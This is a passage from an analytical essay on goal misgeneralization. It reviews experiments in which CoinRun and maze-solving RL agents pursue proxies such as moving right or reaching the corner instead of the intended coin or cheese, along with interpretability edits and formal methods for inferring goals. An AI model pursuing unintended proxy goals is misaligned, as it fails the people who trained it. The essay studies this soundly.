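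During training, the critic helps determine which actions become more probable. In the simplest version, the training process computes the following quantity after each step:

reward + 0.999 × (value estimate after the step) − (value estimate before the step)

Training makes the action more probable in similar situations if the result is positive, meaning the step went better than the critic predicted, and less probable if it is negative. For example, suppose the agent jumps toward a saw, earns no reward, and the critic's estimate falls from 9.5 to 8.5. The result is 0 + 8.49 − 9.5, or about −1, so training makes that jump less probable. After training, the critic no longer affects what the agent does.

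Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. When the end wall was permeable, the estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor continued past it. The critic therefore seems to assign high value to the wall, while the actor favors moving right. Langosco and colleagues call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", because the wall stands in for the coin and movement to the right stands in for the wall.

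The two outputs can differ in this way because they never conflict in training. In every ordinary level, moving right brings the agent closer to the wall, and there is nothing beyond the wall, so training never corrected one output to match the other. This is another case where training doesn't distinguish between two goals, but here the goals belong to different parts of one network, and both parts can be inspected.

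Whether the network has two goals depends on whether a value estimate is evidence of a goal. Training adjusts the critic to make accurate predictions, so a high estimate beside a bare wall looks more like a mistaken expectation of reward than a desire to be near walls. Lewis's principles of fit support this reading, since they identify a desire partly by its typical effects on behavior, and the critic doesn't affect the finished agent's behavior. The critic did influence the actor during training, so someone could ascribe the goal of reaching the wall to the network and its training process taken together. But the actor is much better evidence of the finished agent's goal, and the mismatch between actor and critic doesn't by itself make that goal indeterminate.

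### Traces of the coin inside the network

The critic in *Understanding RL Vision* responded to something like a coin. Its network trained on ordinary CoinRun levels for about two billion steps, ten times as many as Langosco and colleagues' agent. The critic's value estimate can be read as the chance of completing the level, slightly discounted for delay. In one episode, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background happened to appear next to a wall, and the estimate jumped from 95 to 98 percent for a single step. *Understanding RL Vision* attributes this to the network mistaking the shape for a coin. It also identifies one pattern of activity in the middle of the network that responds to coins and another that responds to long walls facing left.

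That network also ran past displaced coins when Langosco and colleagues tried it on their modified levels. A network can therefore detect coins in their usual place without pursuing them elsewhere. The episode with the yellow-brown shape also suggests that the critic might track a coin beside a wall. In Langosco and colleagues' 950 images, however, removing the coin from the end of the level didn't noticeably lower their own critic's estimate, which is evidence against this explanation for that critic. They still allow that the coin may have had some influence. When they mapped which pixels most affected the estimate, the coin showed up occasionally, though the end wall stood out at least as much.

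In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that the agent notices when a coin is out of place. When an agent with ordinary training was unsure which action to take, it could ask for help from an expert agent trained on displaced coins, which then chose the action. Over 1,000 levels, the ordinary agent asked most often at the far right wall and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of a level. Asking at random moments worked significantly better than asking when unsure.

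The agent is uncertain at the wall, and Trinh and colleagues suggest that it may realize there that there is no coin. If so, it had been looking for the coin all along, which would support "reach the coin" as its goal. A simpler explanation is that training levels ended when the agent reached the coin by the wall, so it had no practice at standing beside a bare wall and would be unsure there whatever its goal was. Its confidence when passing a displaced coin is more informative, since it suggests that the coin hardly affected its choice of action.

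Trinh and colleagues trained two more networks to decide when the expert should take over. The one that received the game picture called the expert 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that received only the activity in the first agent's second-to-last layer called the expert 6.1 percent of the time when the coin was present and 13.4 percent when it was absent, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues take this as a sign that the first agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

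The evidence for that claim is weaker than it looks. Coins often lay on ledges in these levels, so calling the expert near ledges was already a good strategy, and the additional network had little need to extract information about coins even if the layer contained some. The result also concerns a late layer, whereas the coin detector in *Understanding RL Vision* was in the middle of a different network. Information about the coin could be present in the middle layers and mostly gone by the end. (Whether an agent that fails to recognize a displaced coin might nonetheless want it is a separate question.)

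### A few displaced coins in training

Koch and colleagues also trained agents in versions of the game that placed the coin at random 2, 3, 6 or 11 percent of the time. They counted how often each agent reached the end of a test level without collecting the coin. Random placement 2 percent of the time cut these misses to about a third of their original frequency, and higher percentages made them rarer. Some of the agents died or got stuck more often, so the number of coins they collected rose by less than their misses fell.

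It may seem surprising that so few displaced coins had such a large effect, because an agent that ignored coins would still hit many of the displaced ones by accident. At Armstrong and colleagues' rate of 59 percent, it would miss the coin in about 41 percent of the levels with displaced coins, or 0.8 percent of all its training levels. The theorem that Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved allows training that only gets close to the best score to produce such an agent, but in practice training mostly produced better ones.

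One reason may be that a miss takes much more training time than a success. Cobbe and colleagues' agent met about two million levels in 256 million steps, or roughly 130 steps per level. An agent that misses the coin and stays at the wall uses all 1,000 steps. If 0.8 percent of levels end that way, they account for about 6 percent of all training steps. So training provided considerably more evidence against ignoring the coin than one would expect from the share of levels alone.

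Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position differently, placing it uniformly at random in the rightmost 20 percent of the level, in increments of 10 percent of the level's length. Most of the coins were therefore not quite at the end, but none was near the middle. Agents trained this way still collected coins anywhere in the test levels.

This training was also consistent with two goals, "reach the coin" and "reach the coin if it is in the last fifth of the level". The agents' behavior fit the broader goal, although no training level had required it. Networks sometimes learn the intended goal even when training leaves room for a rival. In the original experiment they learned a goal involving the right-hand side, perhaps because it is easier to learn, but a modest change to the levels was enough to make them pursue the coin.

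However, none of these results shows what the original agent wanted. Training with displaced coins produces a different network with different dispositions. A child would have grown up liking olives if her parents had served them more often, but that doesn't show that she already likes them. The experiments do show that this type of network can learn to pursue coins, and that small differences in its training history can change which goal it learns.

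### Which goals remain

The table lists eight candidate goals for the original agent. The middle three columns show what the agent did, and the last shows the critic's estimates. A dash means an earlier test ruled the goal out or the critic's estimates add nothing.

| Candidate goal | Training levels | Displaced coin | Permeable end wall | Value estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the level as soon as possible | ruled out | – | – | – |
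| Run a fixed distance | ruled out | – | – | – |
| Reach the coin | fits | ruled out | – | ruled out |
| Reach a coin beside a wall | fits | fits | fits | ruled out |
| Stay at the end wall | fits | fits | ruled out | fits |
| Touch the end wall | fits | fits | fits | fits |
| Get as far right as possible | fits | fits | fits | ruled out |
| Get as far from the start as possible | fits | fits | fits | ruled out |

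Some of these conclusions depend on assumptions about the agent's beliefs. "Reach the coin" is ruled out only if the agent can recognize a displaced coin. The behavioral tests don't rule out "reach a coin beside a wall", because most displaced coins are not beside the end wall, and an agent with this goal would still go right if it expected to find a coin there. The entries for value estimates apply to Langosco and colleagues' critic, and matter only if value estimates are evidence about goals.

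"Touch the end wall" is the only goal on the list that fits every column, partly because it doesn't specify what to do after the first contact. If we disregard the critic, four goals remain, and nobody has yet reported the tests that would distinguish them. For example, starting the agent in the middle of a level, with more open ground to the left than to the right, would distinguish the goal of getting as far right as possible from the goal of getting as far as possible from the start.

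The list also leaves out mixtures. The agent might mostly move right but tend slightly to turn toward a nearby coin. This tendency could account for part of the gap that Armstrong and colleagues measured, though Shah and colleagues' test with the invisible coin suggests that it would have to be very weak. Brown and Young found that their maze agents had graded preferences for many objects, so a mixture shouldn't be dismissed just because it is harder to describe.

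Later accounts of CoinRun often mention only two goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), for instance, describes an agent that learned to head for the end of the level when its designers wanted it to pick up the coin. This is a fair warning that a correct reward can produce the wrong behavior, but it describes the agent's goal more specifically than the evidence supports, and the permeable wall counts against one natural reading of that description. Moving the coin ruled out the coin as the goal, but the agent's behavior on those levels was equally good evidence for every candidate goal that leads to the right.

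This limits how much CoinRun can support the argument for indeterminacy. The argument assumes that two goals fit the agent's behavior equally well, which is false of the coin and the end wall if behavior on test levels counts. It may still be true of other pairs, such as touching the end wall and getting as far right as possible, but so far that is only underdetermination. The trained network would behave in some particular way on a level with the wall on a side branch, and an experimenter could build that level to find out how.

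The same limit applies to asking a person which goal was intended. In Armstrong and colleagues' procedure, one answer is enough because ACE produces only two hypotheses. If the person chooses the coin, that determines what the system pursues next, but it doesn't show which of the rightward goals the original agent had been pursuing.

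## The maze agent: one goal, several goals or neither

Moving the coin hardly affects what the CoinRun agent does, but moving the cheese has a more complicated effect on the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese in mazes. These agents differ only in where the cheese could be during training. One agent always found it in the top-right square, and after training it goes to that square wherever the cheese is. Another found the cheese anywhere in the top-right 5×5 squares, and after training it sometimes goes to the cheese, sometimes to the corner and occasionally to neither.

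The mazes range from 3×3 to 25×25 squares and have no loops, so there is exactly one direct route between any two squares. The agent, drawn as a mouse, starts at the bottom left and sees the whole maze at once. Touching the cheese ends the episode and gives a reward of 10.

### From one square to a region

If the cheese is always in the top-right square during training, the same behavior satisfies "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner". When Langosco and colleagues put the cheese in random places, an agent trained this way ignored it and went to the corner. Turner (2023), in *Maze-Solving Agents*, also found that this agent never goes out of its way for cheese. Turner attributes this to the cheese never being relevant to the agent's decisions in training. But the corner was no more relevant, since an agent that followed the cheese would not have needed to identify the corner. Relevance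 therefore doesn't distinguish the two goals, so the inductive bias of the network and its training method must explain why the agent learned to go to the corner.

The tie disappears when the cheese can lie anywhere in the 5×5 region. The maze generator always leaves nine of those 25 squares open and makes four of them walls. Roughly half of the other 12 are open, which gives about 15 open squares. In a large maze, the route to the corner usually crosses five to nine of these open squares. An agent that went to the corner and stayed there would therefore miss the cheese about half the time.

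With a 2×2 region, the two goals are closer to a tie. The square diagonal to the corner is always a wall, so at most three squares are open, and the route to the corner includes at least two of them. An agent that heads for the corner misses the cheese at most a third of the time, and never if the corner is a dead end.

| Where the cheese could lie in training | Does going to the corner always reach it in training? | Behavior when the cheese is elsewhere |
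|---|---|---|
| Top-right square | yes | never goes out of its way for the cheese |
| Top-right 2×2 | no, but usually | rarely moves toward the cheese |
| Top-right 5×5 | no, misses about half the time | goes to the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others |
| Top-right 15×15 | no, misses often | usually goes to the cheese, sometimes to the corner |

Langosco and colleagues found that agents collected cheese from random places more reliably as the training region grew. They were somewhat surprised that agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Even the agent trained with a 15×15 region, which covers the whole maze in many of the sizes used, sometimes heads for the corner.

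A likely reason is that the two goals can require the same moves for most of an episode, even when they lead to different places. From the bottom left of a large maze, the routes to the cheese and the corner are the same until the agent is almost there. Grietzer and Turner (2023), in *Behavioural Statistics for a Maze-Solving Agent*, point out that with a 5×5 region, the routes nearly always separate inside the region. Training therefore rewarded the agent for turning toward cheese that was close to both it and the corner, but almost never required it to turn toward cheese that was far from itself or from the corner.

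### Forks between the cheese and the corner

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the 5×5 agent in detail. They looked at what it does at a *decision square*, the fork where the route to the cheese leaves the route to the corner. Some mazes have no decision square because the cheese lies on the way to the corner.

The researchers ran the agent once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They then discarded mazes without a decision square and mazes with the cheese in the top-right 5×5 region, which left 5,239 mazes where the two goals conflicted. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of these, which is evidence against describing it as wanting the corner and not the cheese.

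Mini and colleagues then tried to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese from three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner, and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. They used logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the distances into a probability. All three weights were negative, so the agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of the distances was longer. The predictions were right in 82.4 percent of mazes not used to fit the weights, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing "cheese".

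The three distances remove just over a third of the errors. No predictor could remove all of them, because the agent draws each move at random from the probabilities the network outputs. If the agent has a 75 percent chance of turning toward the cheese at some fork, even someone who knew the network perfectly would be wrong about a quarter of runs.

Monte MacDiarmid, a member of the same team, plotted the agent's success in reaching the cheese against the cheese's position over 10,000 mazes with a decision square. The agent always found the cheese when it was in the top-right 5×5 patch. Its success varied clearly, though not linearly, with the cheese's distance from the corner. MacDiarmid noted that the plot isn't direct evidence that this distance causes the difference in success.

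Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent pursues different goals in different contexts, and doesn't choose between them at random. The accuracy figure is better evidence that the choice isn't random than that the agent has several goals. An agent with a single stable set of preferences would also be predictable from distances if it weighed the value of each destination against the time needed to get there. To distinguish such an agent from one with several goals, we have to look at which distances affect its choice.

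### Steps and straight lines

Suppose an agent assigns one fixed value to the cheese and another to the corner, and prefers to get what it values sooner. For a given number of steps along each route, straight-line distance shouldn't affect its choice. Imagine two mazes in which the cheese is 12 steps from the fork. In the first, the path doubles back, so the cheese is just behind a wall. In the second, the path is straight and the cheese is far across the maze. If the agent goes for the cheese more often in the first maze, something other than travel time affects its choice.

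Even the number of steps should matter only a little. With the same discount as in CoinRun, cheese 50 steps away is worth only 4 percent less than cheese 10 steps away. That difference would rarely change the agent's choice unless it valued the two destinations almost equally. Yet Grietzer and Turner report that when they edited mazes by hand to lengthen the path to the cheese, keeping all straight-line distances the same, the agent reliably became less likely to turn toward it.

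The evidence that straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese matters is weak. In these mazes it is correlated with the number of steps (0.886), so their effects are hard to separate. Dropping it from the three features lowered accuracy from 82.4 to 81.7 percent, but in a second batch of 10,000 runs, dropping it did not lower accuracy. Mini and colleagues repeated the analysis on agents with other training regions, from 3×3 to 15×15. The weight on this distance was zero for three of the 13 agents and had the wrong sign for a fourth. Grietzer and Turner say they have low confidence in the effect, and Turner regretted making it a headline result.

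The evidence is much stronger for the distance from the cheese to the corner. It had a negative weight for all 13 agents, and without it the accuracy for the 5×5 agent fell to 75.9 percent. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, an online post by the same team (Turner, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), gives an example from two mazes. In one, the mouse leaves its route to the corner and goes four squares out of its way for cheese. In the other, where the cheese is further from the corner, it does not go even two squares out of its way. An agent with a fixed value for cheese and a goal of saving time would be more likely to make the shorter detour.

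This effect rules out the simplest one-goal account without relying on the doubtful measure. But Grietzer and Turner also describe a more elaborate account that might survive. Suppose the agent gains more each turn the nearer it is to the corner, gets a fixed bonus each turn it is on the cheese, and doesn't know that touching the cheese ends the episode. Let the gain for nearness be 1/(1 + distance) and the bonus 0.7. Staying in the corner is then worth 1 per turn. Staying on cheese two squares from the corner is worth 0.33 + 0.7 = 1.03, so the agent prefers the cheese. If the cheese is nine squares away, staying on it is worth only 0.8, so the agent prefers the corner. If the agent also prefers earlier gains to later ones, the number of steps matters too.

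Grietzer and Turner doubt that a model like this would predict the agent's choices well, but say it deserves a fair test. Lewis's principle of charity also counts against the model, because it implies that the agent has an unreasonable belief. Anyone who had been through thousands of episodes that all stopped at the cheese would expect the next one to stop there too.

An agent that weighs travel times should choose the cheese more often when the corner is further from the fork. On its own, this distance didn't help predict the agent's choice. It did help when Turner, Grietzer and colleagues included it with other features, and one of their readers pointed out that its weight had the predicted sign. Grietzer and Turner treat the result as a statistical artifact, because the sign changes depending on which other features are in the regression. That is reasonable, but it means that the regressions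 are not a clean test of whether the agent weighs travel times.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

The network processes the picture of the maze in layers. A layer about halfway through outputs 128 grids of 16×16 numbers (32,768 in total), and each grid roughly follows the layout of the maze. The grids are called channels, and the numbers in them are called activations. Mini and colleagues looked through the channels and found 11 with high activations at the position of the cheese. When they moved the cheese, the high activations moved with it.

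This could be only a correlation, so they tested whether the channels affect behavior. They ran the network on one maze but replaced the activations in the 11 channels with those from a different maze. If the channels affect the agent only by encoding where the cheese is, then activations from a maze with cheese in the same place should not change its behavior, even if all the walls are different. Activations from a maze with cheese elsewhere should make the agent behave as if the cheese were in that other location.

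Over 200 mazes, activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most probable move at the decision square in 40 percent of cases. Activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed it in 11 percent. The channels therefore mostly transmit the location of the cheese, but not only that, since the second figure would otherwise be close to zero. (It is a separate question whether such a channel encodes a belief about the cheese or a motive to pursue it.)

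A second measure gives a weaker result. Mini and colleagues averaged the change in move probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes, including the many squares where only one move makes sense. The change averaged 0.88 percent with the cheese in the same place and 1.26 percent with the cheese in a random place. For 11 other channels picked at random, the figures were 0.60 and 0.54 percent. As expected, the location of the cheese made a difference only for the cheese-tracking channels. But replacing the activations of these channels affected behavior more than replacing those of the other channels, even when the cheese hadn't moved. Mini and colleagues suggest that they may have happened to pick channels with a large influence in general.

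The researchers could also redirect the agent by setting a single activation in one of the 11 channels to a high value. The agent then often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for places near the route to the top-right corner. One member of the team guessed that editing all 11 channels would send the agent to the top left about half the time but to the bottom right only about 14 percent of the time.

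To measure this, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and calculated the probability of each step on the direct route to a target. They took the geometric mean of these probabilities, which would be 1 if the agent always went straight there. In 13×13 mazes, the average over all targets was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the target gave a higher average than either edit, so the network must also respond to cheese through parts they had not found.

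The agent can ignore an edited location much as it ignores real cheese, especially when that location is far from its usual route. So the edit seems to change one input to a process that also depends on where the location is relative to the corner. It doesn't give the agent an unconditional goal of reaching that location.

### Cheese, corner and direction

The team also found ways to change the influence of the cheese and the corner separately. They recorded the activations at the same layer for the same maze with and without cheese, and called the difference the cheese vector. When they subtracted this vector throughout a run, the agent largely ignored the cheese. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of turning toward the cheese at the fork fell from 0.81 to 0.03. In many mazes the agent behaved as it did when the cheese was hidden.

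The original agent sometimes stops well short of the top-right corner, and it is drawn there more strongly when the highest open square on the right is closer to the corner of the picture. Turner derived a top-right vector in a similar way, by comparing activations for an ordinary maze with those for a copy with an added path to the extreme top right. Adding the difference made the agent go to the corner in mazes where it had stopped short. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector together produced both effects.

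Both edits work in only one direction. Adding the cheese vector doesn't make the agent seek cheese more, and subtracting the top-right vector doesn't make it avoid the corner. The edits therefore don't show that the network contains a desire for cheese and a desire for the corner, each of which can be turned up or down. The cheese result makes sense if the vector affects whether the network detects cheese in a particular place, because the network already detects visible cheese. Turner had no explanation for the corner result.

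Later in the network, the distinction between cheese and corner becomes harder to find. In the last convolutional layer (the last that still has the form of a map), some channels correspond to directions. High activity in channel 121, for example, makes the agent go up. When the cheese is in the top-right 5×5 region, high activity in this channel almost always means that the cheese is above the agent. When the cheese is elsewhere, the activity is often high because the route to the corner goes up. The agent follows it in about 95 percent of these cases and usually misses the cheese.

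Changing this channel's activity changes the agent's behavior. In 1,000 mazes of 15×15 squares with the cheese at the bottom right, the unmodified agent found the cheese 40 percent of the time. Setting channel 121 to zero raised this to 52 percent. Another channel similarly corresponds to "right". When its activity was high at a fork outside the training conditions, the agent went right 98 percent of the time, although the cheese was in that direction in only a third of cases.

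In training, "the cheese is up" and "the corner is up" were nearly always true together, so these late channels didn't have to represent one and not the other. As in the corridor agent with two pushes, the final layers seem to receive mostly a set of pushes in various directions, and both the cheese and the corner contribute to them.

### Turner's argument for several goals

In the discussion under the post by Turner, Grietzer and colleagues, Turner argues that these findings count against the common view that training selects the policies that earn the most reward, and that inductive bias decides only between policies that earn equal reward. This view fits the agent whose cheese was always in one square, because going to that square earned full reward. Turner argues that it doesn't fit the 5×5 agent, because going to the corner would often have missed the cheese in training. If training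 selected for reward first, it should have produced an agent that always goes to the cheese.

Turner concludes that the network learned several goals, or "shards", active to different degrees in different contexts, and that not all of them would maximize training reward on their own. "Reach the cheese" would do so if it applied everywhere, but "go to the corner" would not. An attraction to cheese that works only at close range might not either, since something else would first have to bring the agent across the maze. Shard theory, the view behind this argument, holds that training forms such context-dependent influences from the situations in which reward occurred.

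The argument works against the claim that the agent learned "go to the corner", but it doesn't show that reward failed to take priority over inductive bias. Training reward depends only on what the agent does in training mazes, where it reached the cheese in nearly every episode. The goal "reach the cheese if it is in the top-right region, and otherwise go to the corner" would also have earned full reward, because the cheese was in that region in every training maze. An agent with this goal would ignore cheese elsewhere. So although "reach the cheese" and "go to the corner" earn different rewards in this agent's training mazes, "reach the cheese" earns the same reward as many conditional goals, and inductive bias could have decided between them, as the common picture says.

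Another objection came from a commenter who questioned whether anyone holds the view that Turner attacks. If inductive bias only broke ties, the commenter wrote, training would almost always produce a network that memorized its data, and nobody predicts that. It seemed clear to the commenter that inductive bias does more. This comes close to agreeing with Turner about how training works while denying that the maze agent was needed to show it.

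A reader of Grietzer and Turner's analysis thought that the agent was too limited. With a stronger learning method, or slightly more varied training, such as some mazes with the cheese at the bottom right, the reader expected it to simply seek cheese. There would then be no use in describing it as having several goals. Turner replied that the network was large enough for the task, since one with a quarter as many channels per layer also learned to get the cheese every time. Newly trained copies behaved similarly. But Turner thought that scattering the 25 possible cheese squares over the whole maze might produce an agent that pursues cheese everywhere.

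The reader may well be right about agents trained differently, as the CoinRun results with a few displaced coins suggest, but that wouldn't show that this agent has a single goal.

### Are several goals different from one conditional goal?

Any list of goals can be rewritten as a single goal with conditions. We could say that the agent has two goals, reaching the cheese and reaching the corner, and a rule for which one prevails. We could also say that it has one goal, which is to reach the cheese in one kind of maze and the corner in another. Both descriptions predict the same moves in every maze. If nothing else distinguished them, they would be two ways of stating the same facts.

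An experimenter could distinguish them by testing whether the agent's priorities stay the same within a maze. Suppose the agent turns toward the corner at the fork, but when the experimenter places it two squares further along that route, it turns around and goes back for the cheese. If it had a fixed ranking of cheese and corner for this maze, and merely preferred to reach its goal sooner, it would have even less reason to go for the cheese from the second position. The reversal would suggest that the agent's position changes which goal prevails. A defender of the single goal could add the agent's position to the goal's conditions, but a goal that changes as the agent moves toward it explains very little about where the agent is going.

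Grietzer and Turner weakly suspect that the agent is inconsistent in this way. Their statistics can't show it because they cover only one choice per maze. But the network's probabilities can be calculated for every square, and they mention plots of these probabilities as a source of evidence. The experiment therefore requires a systematic search for reversals but no new training.

The descriptions may also differ in length and naturalness. Cheese and corners are fairly natural things to want, while a single goal that covers the agent's behavior has to mention how far the cheese is from the corner, and perhaps how close it looks. Grietzer and Turner think that even if the agent is consistent, describing it with several goals may be more compact than using a "very gerrymandered-sounding utility function". By Lewis's standard, that would be a reason to prefer several goals. But a fair comparison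 has to include the rule that weighs the goals against each other, since that rule now contains the complexity left out of the goals themselves. The description with several goals is simpler overall only if this rule is simple.

Someone who wants bread and wants to get home may visit a bakery only if it is on the way. This is unsurprising, because she has two ordinary desires and limited time. It would be odder if, for the same walking time, she wanted bread more when the bakery was closer to her home in a straight line. We might then say that she wants bread in some contexts and not in others, or that she has a habit of stopping at bakeries in her neighborhood. The habit description fits the maze agent at least as well, because in training it only ever found cheese near the corner.

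The third possibility is that no goal or short list of goals describes the agent well. In the post's first example maze, the agent settles far below the top-right region without reaching the cheese. Turner, Grietzer and colleagues at first dismissed such cases as exceptions, but later decided that this was a mistake and that the agent's goals are richer than "get cheese" and "go to the top right". Grietzer also thinks that different cheese-tracking channels push the agent toward the cheese under slightly different conditions, so even the goal of reaching cheese may consist of several parts.

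If each exception leads to another goal or another part, "several goals" could fit almost any behavior. Shard theory avoids this criticism because it can predict some results in advance. Before the project began, Turner proposed testing whether straight-line distance to the cheese matters once path length is held fixed, and the team expected that it would. This is the least certain of the three effects. The influence of the distance between the cheese and the corner is much clearer, and it fits the theory's general idea that a goal is more active in situations like those in which the agent found reward. But that influence would also be unsurprising to someone who believed only that networks learn whatever tended to work in training.

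For the agent that always found cheese in the top-right square during training, "reach the cheese" and "reach the top-right corner" fit the training behavior equally well. Moving the cheese ruled out "reach the cheese", provided the agent recognizes cheese in other places. For the 5×5 agent, neither goal is right as it stands. "Several context-dependent goals" is a useful summary of its behavior, but there is not yet evidence that this means anything more than that the cheese and the corner both affect its moves, by amounts that depend on the maze.

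This agent also shows that naturalness can favor the wrong goal if we consider only behavior in training. "Reach the cheese" fit all of that behavior and is simpler than any of the conditional goals that fit equally well, so on Lewis's view it would be the default. But Lewis would also count how the agent behaves when the cheese is elsewhere, and a more complicated description then fits better.

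## Gridworlds: calculating which goal fits, and goals that differ by degree

To choose fairly between describing the maze agent as having several goals or one conditional goal, we would need to know how well each description predicts its moves and how complicated each is. In a *gridworld*, a simulated world of squares where an agent moves up, down, left or right, researchers can calculate exactly how well a description predicts the agent's moves. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives a method for this, and Langosco and colleagues based their formal definition of goal misgeneralization on it.

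### Agents and devices

The first step is to check whether ascribing a goal to a system helps to predict it at all. Any system can be described as an *agent*, by what it pursues, or as a *device*, by how it reacts to its inputs, but one description may predict its behavior much more simply. Physics describes a thrown stone better, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The device description of a network that plays Go is a long list of weights, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

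The gridworld that Orseau and colleagues used contains four colored balloons. A device there reacts only to its last move and to the kind of square in front of it. That makes 24 possible contexts and about 280 trillion ways to assign a move to each. An agent heads for one of the four balloons and sometimes slips. The *device mixture* is the average probability that all the devices give to an observed path, weighted by how plausible each device was beforehand. The *agent mixture* is the same kind of average over goals. If the observer starts out with equal confidence in both, Bayes' rule gives

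P(agent | path) = agent mixture / (agent mixture + device mixture)

A path that ran in circles for 25 steps was about 280 million times more probable under the device mixture than under the agent mixture, while a path straight to a balloon was about 940 times more probable under the agent mixture. A path that took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away was also much more probable under the agent mixture, because few reactive rules would have reached the balloon at all.

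Orseau and colleagues call these probabilities subjective because they depend on what the observer knew beforehand. A high probability of "agent" means only that attributing a goal to the system is a simple way to predict its behavior.

In Langosco and colleagues' definition, a policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the test environment and its paths there are, on average, more probable under the agent mixture than under the device mixture. This doesn't identify the goal. For that they use the posterior over goals, which is the probability of each goal after seeing the path:

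P(goal | path) is proportional to P(path | goal) × P(goal)

### Four paths built by hand

Langosco and colleagues tested the definition in a 20×20 gridworld with a movable marker for the intended goal. The candidate goals were each accessible square and the marker itself, wherever it was, all with equal prior probability. They constructed paths by hand to imitate four kinds of policy, rather than training a network. In the table, g is the marker's fixed square in training, and the two mixture columns give negative logarithms, so a smaller number means a more probable path.

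| Policy imitated | Marker | Path | Agent mixture | Device mixture | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful, in training | on g | shortest route to g | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Misgeneralizes its goal | random square | shortest route to g | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Has memorized one route | on g | random moves until it meets that route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | random square | shortest route to the marker | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

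The calculation correctly separates the broken policy from the other three. However, it gives the same value, 0.9999, to a path that ignores the moved marker and one that follows it, because both are efficient routes to some location. Only the posterior over goals could distinguish these two paths, and the published table doesn't include it.

The result shows that the method recognizes goal pursuit in paths that someone built to pursue a goal. The misgeneralizing paths imitate what the maze agents did, but the result isn't evidence about trained networks. Langosco and colleagues also acknowledge that useful priors over goals are hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable as environments grow.

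### How the odds change

The posterior is easy to work out for just two goals, "go to square g" and "go to the marker". Suppose an observer starts by giving them equal probability. While the marker lies on g, the same moves are best for both goals, so each move is as likely under one goal as under the other. Each step multiplies the odds by 1, so they are still 1:1 after ten million steps.

The experimenter then moves the marker. Suppose the agent makes the best move 90 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of the four moves at random. The best move then has a probability of 0.9 + 0.1/4 = 0.925, and each of the others has 0.025. Each time the agent moves toward g when a different move would be best for reaching the marker, the odds in favor of g grow by a factor of 0.925/0.025 = 37. After three such steps they are 37³, or about 50,000:1. Orseau and colleagues define a slip as always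 a wrong move, which gives a factor of 27 per step and about 20,000:1 after three. The factor is smaller where two moves are equally good for g, since each then has a probability of 0.475.

In practice nobody knows the slip rate beforehand, so both teams average over all rates from 0 to 100 percent. The strength of a test then depends on how reliable the agent has been so far. If the observer has seen only three steps, all toward g and away from the marker, the odds in favor of g are just 27:1, because the agent might want the marker and be very bad at reaching it. If the agent had first made 100 best moves in a row with the marker on g, the same three steps would give odds of nearly 5 million to one. So training can make a later test much more decisive, even though it leaves the odds between the two goals even. This assumes that the agent slips no more often in the new situation than in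 the old one, which may not hold for a network off-distribution.

A third possible goal is "go to g until the thousandth episode, then to the marker". Before the thousandth episode, it requires the same moves as "go to g" in every level. If the agent trains for 900 episodes and then heads for g in ten distinguishing levels, its behavior all but eliminates "go to the marker". But an observer who began by thinking "go to g" a thousand times more probable than the delayed goal will still think it a thousand times more probable, because both goals fit the behavior equally well. Another distinguishing level after the thousandth episode would tell these two goals apart, but it wouldn't exclude a goal that changes at the two-thousandth.

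The delayed goal isn't on Langosco and colleagues' list, which amounts to giving it a prior of zero. Orseau and colleagues have a version of their method that allows for changes of goal. The chance of a switch at step t is 1/(t + 1), so a switch becomes less likely the longer the path has lasted. For a path that headed toward one balloon and then turned to another, this version fit much better than the device mixture, while the fixed-goal version fit worse than the mixture. When no switch occurs, allowing for switches only lowers the probability of a path of t steps by at most a factor of t + 1. But it is still a choice of prior, and the right prior depends on how natural the rival goals are.

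Sometimes we can instead rule out a goal by knowing how the network works. If its weights no longer change, it has no memory between episodes, and nothing on the screen counts them, it can't start behaving differently because it has reached the thousandth episode, so it can't have the delayed goal. It could still have the goal "go to g unless the marker is on this one square that nobody has tested", because its input shows where the marker is.

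Odds of 1:1 after training show only that the evidence underdetermines which goal to ascribe to the agent. The odds would also be 1:1 if there were no fact about which goal the agent had.

### Two ways that behavior can fail to identify a reward

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behavior, were studying the same problem long before the goal misgeneralization experiments. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) separated two causes of failure to identify the reward function.

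No behavior in any environment can remove *representational unidentifiability*. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four squares, for example, produce the same behavior as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because only the zero point and the unit differ, as with Davidson's Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Amin and Singh, like Davidson, regard this difference as superficial. They also include in this category the reward function that gives every square the same reward, which no behavior can refute because it makes all behavior optimal.

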